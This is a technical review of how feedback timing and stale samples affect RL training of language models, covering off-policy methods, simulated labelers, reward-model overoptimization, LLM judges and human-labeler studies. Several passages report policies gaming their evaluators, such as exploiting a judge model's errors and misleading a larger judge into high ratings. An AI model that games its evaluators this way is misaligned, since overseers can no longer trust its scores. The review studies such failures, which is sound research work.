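*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) avoids importance weights by using a property of the optimal policy, the one that makes the best trade-off between reward and penalty. Let $R$ be an answer's score after subtracting the KL penalty, as in ordinary RLHF, with $\beta$ again setting the penalty's strength. Under the optimal policy, $R$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. For example, if a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the two values of $R$ become equal when the correct answer's probability relative to the wrong one has grown by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. This condition can be checked on any set of answers, regardless of which version of the policy generated them.

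For a group of $m$ answers, the method, called GGPO, minimizes

$$\beta \log \frac{e^{R_1/\beta} + \dots + e^{R_m/\beta}}{m} \;-\; \frac{R_1 + \dots + R_m}{m}$$

which is zero only when all the values of $R$ are equal. The formula needs the answers' probabilities under the current policy and the reference model $\rho$, but not under the policy that generated them. Every 160 updates, the method replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. This matters a great deal: with a fixed reference, average accuracy was 33.0% instead of 46.6%.

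Zhang and Zhang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 8,000 updates and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. They made between 8 and 128 updates from each collection of answers.

| Method | Accuracy with 8 updates per collection | Accuracy with 128 updates per collection |
|---|---|---|
| GGPO | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| AGRO | 45.1% | about 40.9% |
| GRPO | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | not tested | 40.7% |

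Across five delays from 8 to 128 updates, GGPO's accuracy stayed between 46.32% and 46.64%, with no clear trend. GRPO's accuracy barely changed up to 64 updates and then fell. Like GGPO, AGRO uses no importance weights, and in theory the two methods have the same optimal policy. AGRO still lost 4.2 points, so dropping the weights is not enough to make a method tolerate staleness. The results at 8 and 128 updates are averages of three runs, and the others are from single runs.

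For human feedback, the main benefit of this tolerance would be fewer waits. A run of 8,000 updates needs 1,000 collections at 8 updates each, but only 63 at 128. If training paused for a day after each collection so that people could judge the outputs, the total wait would fall from nearly three years to nine weeks. Other methods tolerate longer lags. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) replace importance weighting with a regression objective and report effective training at lags of more than 400 updates. Tian and colleagues, using their rule for excluding harmful outputs, needed only four collections in 4,096 updates and matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models.

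Even GGPO needs new answers eventually. When Zhang and Zhang trained with it on a fixed pool of answers, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 33% to 60% by update 240 and then declined.

### When old outputs cause collapse

The level of staleness at which training fails varies between experiments. GRPO worked with 64 updates per collection in Zhang and Zhang's experiments, but Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, saw it collapse at a lag of 8. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model trained stably on mathematics problems without lag, but collapsed around update 220 with a lag of 8 updates, around update 150 with a lag of 16, and around update 130 with a lag of 32. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

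Before the collapses, successive updates began to push the policy in similar directions, whereas without lag their directions were nearly unrelated. Stale outputs can keep pushing the policy toward a change it has already made, just as late corrections keep shortening answers that are already the right length.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found that the risk of collapse depends on staleness and learning rate together. They trained two Llama models at four learning rates and three refresh intervals (the number of updates between deliveries of the current policy to the generators). Runs stayed stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore meant halving the learning rate to keep training stable, much as theory predicts for delayed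 gradients. The policy then learns more slowly.

Among the runs that collapsed, those with longer intervals did not collapse sooner, whereas they did in Xu and colleagues' experiments. However, Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh, so their timings are less precise at longer intervals.

A short test can miss the harm from stale samples, because stale runs sometimes score higher at first. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of 1 stayed near a score of 0.30, while a run with a lag of 8 reached about 0.34, then fell to 0.14 by step 449. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports a milder loss, with lower average accuracy for GRPO and two related methods when updates per collection rose from 4 to 16.

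Software faults can also make an algorithm look less tolerant of outdated samples than it is. With a refresh every 96 updates, Pan saw accuracy on grade-school mathematics peak at 73% to 74% and then fall below 30% in all three runs. The program had been comparing the current policy with a recomputed copy of itself instead of the version that wrote the outputs, so every probability ratio was 1 and the clip never took effect. At the same refresh interval, truncated importance sampling with the correct probabilities gave a final accuracy of 76% to 79%. Other reported collapses may have the same cause, since the training library's documentation describes this set-up as a common pattern.

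### Limits of an automatic scorer

These experiments can show that training still works with outputs of a certain age, but they can't show that people can judge those outputs faster without judging them less well. A program gives the same score after a second as after two weeks, while people can tire, change their standards or make more mistakes under pressure. The program also returns every score, so easy cases aren't overrepresented as they are when a batch closes before people finish labeling the hard ones.

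Most of the recent studies score solutions to mathematics problems by checking the final answer, which involves no human judgement. A correct answer stays correct however much the policy changes. Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiment with summaries is closer to human feedback, but the reward model stayed fixed during each run, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from an outdated reward model.

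Automatic scores are also far more plentiful than human labels. Zhang and Zhang's runs each trained on about two million scored answers. At ten seconds per answer, one person would need about 5,700 hours to judge the answers from one run. A project that relies on people would have to use far fewer labels or train a reward model to supply the rest, and either choice could change how much staleness the training can tolerate.

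## Experiments with simulated labelers: frequent updates, gains and collapse

In the experiments on outdated samples, the scoring standard stayed fixed during each run. When people supply the feedback, new labels change the reward model, so the policy's own outputs help shape the target it trains toward. Researchers study this loop with a simulated labeler, a large model that supplies preference labels in place of people. It answers immediately and at little cost, so a team can collect new labels after every batch.

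### Updating after every 64 labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compared four ways of collecting and using labels. The policy was a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. The simulated labeler was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. For each pair of responses, it computed a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and sampled a choice from it, so it sometimes chose the response it scored lower. The researchers used 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, with one choice per prompt. They measured progress by having the same labeler compare each trained policy with the starting model on 1,000 other prompts.

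| Version | Labels between policy changes | Responses compared | What happens when labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | All of them | Two random responses from the starting policy | Train a reward model once, then the policy |
| Periodic | 25,600 (400 batches) | Two random responses from the latest policy | Restart both models and retrain on all labels so far |
| Online | 64 | Two chosen at random from 16 by the current policy | Adjust both models slightly |
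| Uncertainty-guided | 64 | The two of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain | Adjust both models slightly |

The uncertainty-guided version adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each making its own prediction. It sends the labeler the pair of responses on which these predictions vary most. For a prompt about a sentence's sentiment, for example, the labeler would choose between "positive" and "Neutral" rather than between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

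This version used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result the offline version got with 200,000. The periodic and online versions also did much better than the offline one.

The paper's larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. For each of the two methods, Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after $n$ labels to the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

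and predicted that the uncertainty-guided version with a million labels would match the offline version with a billion. Since no run had more than 200,000 labels, this extends one curve five-fold and the other 5,000-fold. The result is very sensitive to the exponents $b$. Going from a ten-fold gain at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold gain at a million implies that one exponent is about 2.2 times the other. If it were 1.8 times, the gain would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that offline training would eventually win every comparison, which is doubtful when all its labels describe the starting policy's outputs.

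Even the measured ten-fold gain isn't a clean estimate of the value of fast feedback. The online and uncertainty-guided versions both update every 64 labels, so any difference between them comes mainly from asking more informative questions. The online version also differs from the slower ones in several ways besides timing:

- It never restarts its models, while the periodic version restarts both in every round.
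- For each batch of labels, it trains the policy on 512 ordered pairs of responses, compared with 128 in the offline version. It gets the extra pairs from a second batch of prompts that needs no labels, and by picking out the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.
- Its update rule includes an extra term, which the slower versions lack.

A cleaner test would run the online algorithm unchanged and deliver each batch of labels 10 or 100 batches late, which none of the four versions does. The simulated labeler also doesn't reproduce the mistakes people make when they hurry. Because it also judges the final results, matching any flaws in its preferences raises the score.

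The experiment shows how much a method like this would depend on turnaround. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 batches. If training waits for each batch, the total wait is 42 minutes with an eight-second turnaround, 65 days with a five-hour turnaround and 12 years with a two-week turnaround. The periodic version collects all 200,000 labels in eight rounds, which would mean 16 weeks of waiting with a two-week turnaround.

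### The collapse and its remedy

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, according to Asghari and colleagues. Developers could go back to a policy saved before the collapse, or lower the learning rate to postpone it, but both gave a worse policy than the new algorithm. The paper's remedy is to add a small positive constant, $\varepsilon$, to the signal for every response. For a response $y$ compared with another response $y'$, the policy's parameters move in the direction

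$$\left(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that $y$ would win, and $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The last term keeps the policy near an anchor $\bar\pi$, a running average of the policy's past parameters. The algorithm sums this term over the words of the response.

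The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, the two signals are +0.3 and −0.3 without the constant $\varepsilon$. Adding an illustrative $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 changes them to +0.35 and −0.25. The gap between the signals stays the same, but the push toward the better response becomes stronger than the push away from the worse one.

Asghari and colleagues don't explain the collapse or give the size of the constant, so any explanation has to be inferred from the formula. The constant is the same for overrated and underrated responses, so it can't correct the reward model's errors. Its success suggests that ordinary overoptimization isn't the full explanation and that at least part of the problem lies in how the policy updates.

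Another candidate is the downward pushes. Training can keep lowering a response's probability indefinitely, and the probability it removes has to go to other responses, which may be worse. The constant weakens these pushes. However, this explanation is incomplete. If the responses were a fair sample from the policy, adding a constant would make no difference on average, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

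The responses are not a fair sample, though, because the policy picks each word from only its five most likely options when generating responses for comparison. Repeating the calculation for those five words gives an average push of $\varepsilon\,\nabla \log \pi(S)$, where $\pi(S)$ is their combined probability. The constant therefore keeps moving probability back toward the words that are already most likely. Without it, downward pushes could gradually shift probability to words outside the top five, which no comparison tests. Selecting the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for training makes the sample even less representative.

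The anchor would not stop such a leak, because it is a moving average that follows the policy. If each update keeps 99% of the old average, a policy that moves at a steady pace stays 99 updates ahead of its anchor, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far. A slow leak would also fit the finding that a lower learning rate only delays the collapse.

Developers could test this explanation by sampling from the full vocabulary and training on randomly chosen pairs. The constant should then make little difference. If it still prevented the collapse, the cause would have to be something else, such as large random swings in the updates.

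### How a reward model overfits to a changing policy

A reward model that learns from each batch as it arrives can fit noise in the labels. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, and ten of the 64 pairs in a batch differ mainly in length. There is a 17% chance that most of those ten labels favour the longer answer. If the reward model relies heavily on this batch, the policy starts to write longer answers before other labels can correct the mistake. With 100 such labels, the chance of a misleading majority is below 2%. A lower learning rate spreads the reward model's learning over more batches, but it also slows its response to new kinds of output.

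Recent labels also cover a narrow range of answers. Once a policy has stopped writing rude answers, new comparisons contain none, so nothing in the new data keeps the score for rudeness low. Later updates may raise that score by accident, and the policy can then learn to write rude answers again.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, reproduced a failure of this kind in a small simulation. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space instead of writing text, and true quality peaked at one point. The reward model was a small neural network. In each of 4,000 iterations, it received the true quality of five new points and trained on the latest 50. The policy first approached the best point and then drifted away. The labels contained no errors, so this kind of collapse can happen without label noise.

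A feedback loop caused the collapse. The policy moved toward points that the reward model overrated, and by the time new data corrected the error, the policy had moved on to other overrated points. Keeping the latest 500 points instead of 50 did not reliably prevent this. Keeping all of them, which came to 20,000 by the end, let the policy get close to the best point. A larger reward model, with 256 units per layer instead of 32, also largely prevented the collapse. A small network probably can't fit the recent points without disturbing its predictions elsewhere.

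Gauthier and colleagues also changed the policy's objective to lower the reward for outputs that the reward model appears to overrate. They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with another language model as the judge. When the correction used the simulated labeler's own preferences, the new policy won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A practical version, which estimates the reward model's errors from how its predictions change between updates, won 55%.

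Retraining the reward model on all labels avoids forgetting, but it takes a lot of computation when updates are frequent. Over eight rounds, it processes 4.5 times as much data as training on each label once. If a team retrained after every batch of 64 labels, a run with 200,000 labels would process nearly 1,600 times as much. The online procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* refits the reward model to the whole dataset after every new comparison, which is convenient for proofs but impractical for a large model.

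Asghari and colleagues' online version uses each batch of labels for a single reward-model update and then discards it. Training stayed stable, although Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that this approach should be risky. One likely reason is the reward model's capacity, since it started from a language model with 9 billion parameters. Using each label once also prevents the reward model from memorizing labels through repetition. A compromise would be to keep updating the same reward model but mix some old labels into every batch, which would limit both forgetting and computation.

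Using a reward model was still worthwhile. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the choices, their best result was somewhat better than offline training but well short of their online version.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* updates the reward model at each training step on the policy's latest outputs, using a self-supervised objective instead of new human labels. This can help the reward model adapt to new kinds of output, but without new human judgement, errors that people would have noticed may persist.

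### Overoptimization over several rounds

When a team retrains in rounds, the policy can change a lot in each one. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy in four rounds. In each round, a simulated labeler with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly all the configurations with eight random seeds.

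In the first round, the policy's true score turned negative once the policy had moved far from the starting model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from that model kept positive true scores at the same distance. The gap between the reward model's scores and the true scores narrowed over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimization remained in every configuration.

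Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. By the fourth round, this meant labels on 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000, so the advantage may have come from quantity. When Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, sampling equally from every round still did slightly better than using only the newest labels. Old labels may have stayed useful because the policy restarted from the same model each round and, as it trained, again produced the kinds of output those labels describe.

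Averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds was no better overall than using the latest model. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score gave results close to those from pooling all the labels.

The starting policy for each round also affected the results, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

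Asghari and colleagues' online policy also continues from its latest version, but it kept improving, perhaps because it moved less between labels. It made two updates before the next labels arrived, while Wolf and colleagues' policy trained for thousands of steps against one reward model with a very weak KL penalty. Frequent labels may stop overoptimization before it becomes hard to reverse, though neither experiment tested this directly. Wolf and colleagues also didn't compare four rounds of 1,000 labels with one round of 4,000, so their results can't separate the benefit of new labels from that of more labels.

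Refreshing the reward model more often can also make training worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which reweights old labels to fit the current policy, tested refreshes after every 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training samples, and the longest interval gave the best results. The paper suggests this is because each refresh also resets the value function, a network that predicts the expected reward, and the policy learns poorly until this network has caught up. The harm here probably comes from the reset rather than the newer reward model.

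The same work shows that the effects of other changes can easily be mistaken for a benefit of updating the reward model. Each refresh also moved the reference point for the KL penalty to the current policy, which let the policy move further from its starting point. In a summarization test with one run per method, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method, which also updated the reward model, reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not require a new reward model.

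### Scoring outputs directly with a language model

A developer can avoid a stale reward model by skipping the reward model and having a general-purpose language model score each output during training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) introduced this method as direct RLAIF, short for direct reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The language model rates an output from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 50% probability to 7 and 50% to 8, the score is 7.5.

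For summaries, human evaluators preferred the directly trained policy to the starting model 74% of the time. The figure was 68% for a policy trained with a conventional reward model, which had learned from the same language model's preferences. When evaluators compared the two trained policies, they preferred the directly trained one 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring helped both by avoiding staleness and by keeping information that a reward model loses when it learns from another model's labels. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so the six-point difference doesn't measure the harm from stale labels.

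Direct scoring judges every new kind of output immediately, but the judge can be wrong, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school mathematics problems, using a fixed language model as a judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. When a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge for 150 steps, the judge went from accepting 69% of its test answers to accepting 90%, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. When the same policy trained on actual correctness instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

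Within about 23 steps, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. At one minute per step, that is less than half an hour, so human checks with a five-hour turnaround would have come too late. Larger judges from the same family were harder to exploit, but even with a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy stayed flat while acceptance rose.

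Using several judges doesn't necessarily help if they share a weakness. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that doubts shared by the judges led the trained model to refuse, and that the effect persisted with a jury of judges.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Policies trained with judges that scored outputs without reasoning earned rising rewards from those judges, while the large model's ratings of them fell. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned high ratings from the large model as well as from their judges. Both kinds of judge had agreed with the large model about equally well on a fixed set of examples, so that test did not predict how they would perform in training.

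However, Liu and colleagues found that the successful policies got their high ratings partly by misleading the large model, and that the misleading outputs also fooled a different judge on a public benchmark. Such outputs would be scored as improvements in an experiment that uses the same simulated labeler for training and evaluation.

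## Experiments with paid human labelers in the training loop

Testing whether a fast loop makes labels worse requires human labelers. Most trials that compare ways of timing human labels date from 2017 to 2022. They used models far weaker than today's, but few later trials have repeated the comparisons.

### Asking throughout training or only at the start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players from people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors took an average of three to five seconds to compare a pair. The policy kept acting while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model learned from their answers.

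To test whether the questions had to continue during training, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents whose reward models learned only from clips gathered at the beginning. These agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same moves in endless volleys. An untrained player often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so the reward model probably learned a lot about losing points from the early clips and little about scoring them.

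Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback during training. However, the labels in the comparison behind this conclusion came from a program that immediately picked the clip with the higher true reward, so the result can't show how people's answers change when they have to keep up with training.

The trials with human labelers had only one run per task. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of program-generated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of those. Christiano and colleagues suspected that labeling mistakes, disagreements between contractors and uneven timing contributed to the weaker results. Contractors signed up for time slots, so labels could arrive in bursts that covered only the policy's behavior during those hours. One simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor departed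 from the usual schedule. A short average turnaround may therefore be less useful if labels arrive irregularly.

The plan was to collect most labels early in training. For Atari, the intended labeling rate halved after 5 million frames and fell to a third of its initial value after 10 million. The reward model was trained on only the latest 3,000 of about 5,500 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence.

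### A continuous loop for language models

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues brought this approach to language models, using people hired through the labeling company Scale AI. The policy, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, continued book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style in one set of tasks. In another, it summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Labelers picked the best of four outputs.

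The system tied the number of labels to the policy's progress. Before the policy wrote output number $n$ of a planned $N_\pi$ = 2 million, the system had to have

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number gathered before training and $N$ is the final total. Three-quarters of the labels gathered during training were due by the halfway point. If people fell behind, training paused. To keep them supplied with work, the system sent its requests ahead of the schedule, so that at least 1,000 queries were always outstanding.

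The pause and the queue together limited how old a label could be when it arrived. Suppose a run gathered 10,000 of its 60,000 labels before training. At first, the schedule would require one new label for every 20 outputs, so a query 1,000 places ahead would be due about 20,000 outputs later, or 39 batches of 512.

The reward model was trained once before policy training began and 19 more times during the run, at equal intervals in the number of labels. Each time, it started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. Retraining became less frequent as the labeling schedule slowed. If the 19 retrainings divided the labels into 20 equal parts, the first came after about 99 batches, and the reward model stayed fixed for about 870 batches after the last, or 22% of the run.

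Faster labelers would probably have made little difference to this system, because a label could wait longer for the next retraining than it had taken to arrive. In the example, the system retrained after about every 2,500 labels, whereas Asghari and colleagues' loop with simulated labelers updated after every 64.

### How much the fresh labels helped

For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained offline versions with the same number of labels, all collected on outputs of the original language model. They then showed summaries of 1,024 texts from each dataset to three labelers per text and took the majority choice.

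| Task | Labels | Online version preferred | Offline version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |
| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |

The TL;DR figure appears as 71% in the paper's introduction, with no explanation of the difference. The style tasks may have shown no benefit because they needed so few labels. Policies trained with 5,000 labels did as well as those trained with 20,000.

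With 1,024 texts, the standard error of these percentages is about 1.5 points, so the choice of texts can't explain the result for summaries. Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out, because repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. On TL;DR, the policy trained with 60,000 online labels won only 40% of comparisons with one trained on 30,000. Extra labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so these chance differences may be almost as large as the gap between online and offline training. The online version won by similar margins on both datasets, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but that is only two pairs of runs.

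Ziegler and colleagues also used ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. On news, the online version averaged 28.7 and the offline version 25.6. On Reddit posts, the averages were 11.2 and 11.1. The researchers warned that even the gap on news might be largely noise.

Ziegler and colleagues report in the paper's appendix that they had expected online collection to be crucial, so they asked Scale for very fast turnaround, and that they collected the offline labels under the same requirement. The experiment suggests that, for summaries, labels on current outputs were better than labels on old ones. It can't show whether the pressure for speed made the labels worse, because both versions used labels collected under that pressure.

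### Checking labelers while the loop runs

To find careless workers, Scale mixed test items into the real work. A few trusted labelers first judged outputs of the original language model, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed. Freelancers who did badly on these items lost access to the task.

This check takes time because workers must answer several test items before a guesser stands out. Suppose one item in ten is a test, careful labelers match the expected answer 80% of the time, and someone guessing among four options matches it 25% of the time. After ten tests, the guesser will usually stand out, but will also have supplied 90 real labels. In a batched system, the developer can remove those labels before training. In the online system, some had already reached the reward model by the time Scale identified the worker. Developers could later retrain the reward model without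 them, but the policy would already have learned from the affected scores.

The test items also became easier to recognise. They were outputs of the original model, so at first they looked just like the real work. As the policy changed, its outputs stopped resembling the test items, and a labeler could in principle label those items carefully and rush the rest. Replacing the test items would have required trusted labelers to keep judging the latest outputs, which would have added another delay. The offline version didn't have this problem because all its outputs came from the original model. If its labels were better as a result, the comparison understates the benefit of fresh labels.

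In an earlier version of the system, labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10. Their ratings drifted during training as they adjusted to the changing outputs, so the same score could mean different things at different times. Comparisons avoid this problem because labelers judge both outputs by the same standard.

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on 100 queries for each of two tasks. Each query had four options, so random guessing would give 25% agreement. Pairs of labelers agreed 38% of the time on cheerful continuations and 46% on TL;DR summaries, compared with 62% and 61% for pairs of authors. The gap shows that a shared understanding of the task allowed much better agreement than the labelers reached. All these queries used outputs of the original model, so the figures can't show whether labeling got worse as training went on.

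One accident showed that rapid feedback needs a way to stop the system. A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy pursued what labelers disliked while still writing fluent text. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to halt training, like the cord workers pull on a Toyota assembly line.

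### Why the policy learned to copy

The summarization policies trained with 60,000 online labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred the policies' summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries even more often, for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

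The instructions penalized inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the copying policies were accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for policies trained to imitate human-written summaries. A careful labeler following the instructions might therefore have chosen the copied text.

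Labelers may also have used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy, since they could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the source. The policy would then have learned the shortcut along with the preference for accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the difficulty of quality control in online collection for their failure to detect and penalize this behaviour. But they had no record of how labelers reached their decisions and no group working at a slower pace, so they couldn't show that the shortcut caused the policy to copy or that time pressure led labelers to use it.

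A follow-up project provides indirect evidence that a preference for copied news text is not a sign of careless labeling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labelers, supervised them closely and paid them by the hour. These labelers also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries, with average scores of 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. Much of the gap came from length, and adjusting for it reduced the score for the copied sentences to 5.68. The researchers then examined 20 cases with a strong preference for the copied sentences. The human-written summary left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10.

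The Reddit results fit the shortcut explanation better. The closely managed labelers gave simple copying methods poor ratings on Reddit posts, whereas Scale's labelers had preferred the first three sentences to the human summaries 97% of the time. However, the later project also used new instructions and limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), where the earlier limit was 75. Copied sentences may have covered less of the post within the shorter limit.

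Copying also depended on the model that training started from. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a model already trained on human-written summaries, the final policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. The policies in the 2020 project all started from such a model, so better labeling can't be the only reason their summaries used original wording.

### Slower labeling under close supervision

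Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches because each batch could take much longer, leaving time to check the labels, and because a fault in one part of the software would no longer stop the rest.

Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach and changed how they worked with labelers. New recruits did paid practice comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. To stay on the project, they had to meet minimum standards for speed and agreement. Labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. They could also discuss difficult cases with the researchers in a shared chat room, at office hours or on video calls.

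The raw agreement figures aren't directly comparable across projects, because people chose from four options in 2019 and from two in 2020. One way to adjust for guessing is

$$\text{adjusted agreement} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

which gives 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect agreement. The table shows observed agreement, with the adjusted figure in brackets.

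| Project and task | Between labelers | Labelers with researchers | Between researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful continuations | 38% (17%) | 44% (25%) | 62% (49%) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, TL;DR | 46% (28%) | 38% (17%) | 61% (48%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, TL;DR | 72% (44%) | 77% (54%) | 73% (46%) |

On TL;DR, researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects after the adjustment. The comparisons were therefore probably about equally difficult in both, which suggests the labelers' improvement was real. The 77% comes from a subset with many researcher labels. The estimate for the whole training set is 73%, or 46% after adjustment, still far above the 2019 level.

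Batches also made it easier to detect changes in labelers' standards. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the same two sources, an early model and the human-written summaries. A change over time in labelers' preference between these would probably have meant that their standards had changed too, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

Taking the most common answer from three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, and leaving out the less reliable workers didn't help, so moderately noisy labels from a trained group like this one were still worth using.

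The resulting policies did well. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. It would be wrong to credit slower labeling alone, given how much else had changed:

- The policies had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters instead of 774 million.
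- They started from models trained on human-written summaries.
- The policy no longer shared a network with the value function, which improved training.
- The team filtered the Reddit posts and rewrote the instructions.

The project also relied much less on fresh labels. According to the published counts, only about 23% of the comparisons behind the final reward models included an output from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the others involved early models or human-written summaries. Good results therefore didn't require a continuous supply of labels on the latest policy's outputs, at least while a KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point.

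A reward model trained on old labels became unreliable when the policy moved further from the outputs that had been labeled. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labelers' ratings of the summaries rose and then fell, and the reward model eventually gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. Only about 6% of the comparisons used to train that model included an output from a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

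### Weekly updates

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested batched collection on a conversational assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with it and chose between two replies at each turn. The team gathered helpfulness comparisons in three stages:

- 44,000 on replies from the initial model.
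- 52,000 on replies picked by rejection sampling, in which the initial model wrote several replies, most often 16, and a reward model chose the best.
- 22,000 on replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks.

The paper calls the last stage "online", although each round trained a new policy on all the data collected so far. At about 4,400 comparisons a week, this stage was closer to batched collection.

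Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on all three stages to an earlier one trained without the weekly data. But the newer assistant also had about 20% more training data and better training settings. For a fairer test, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. The first used the 44,000 comparisons collected with the initial model, and the second used about 15,000 from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

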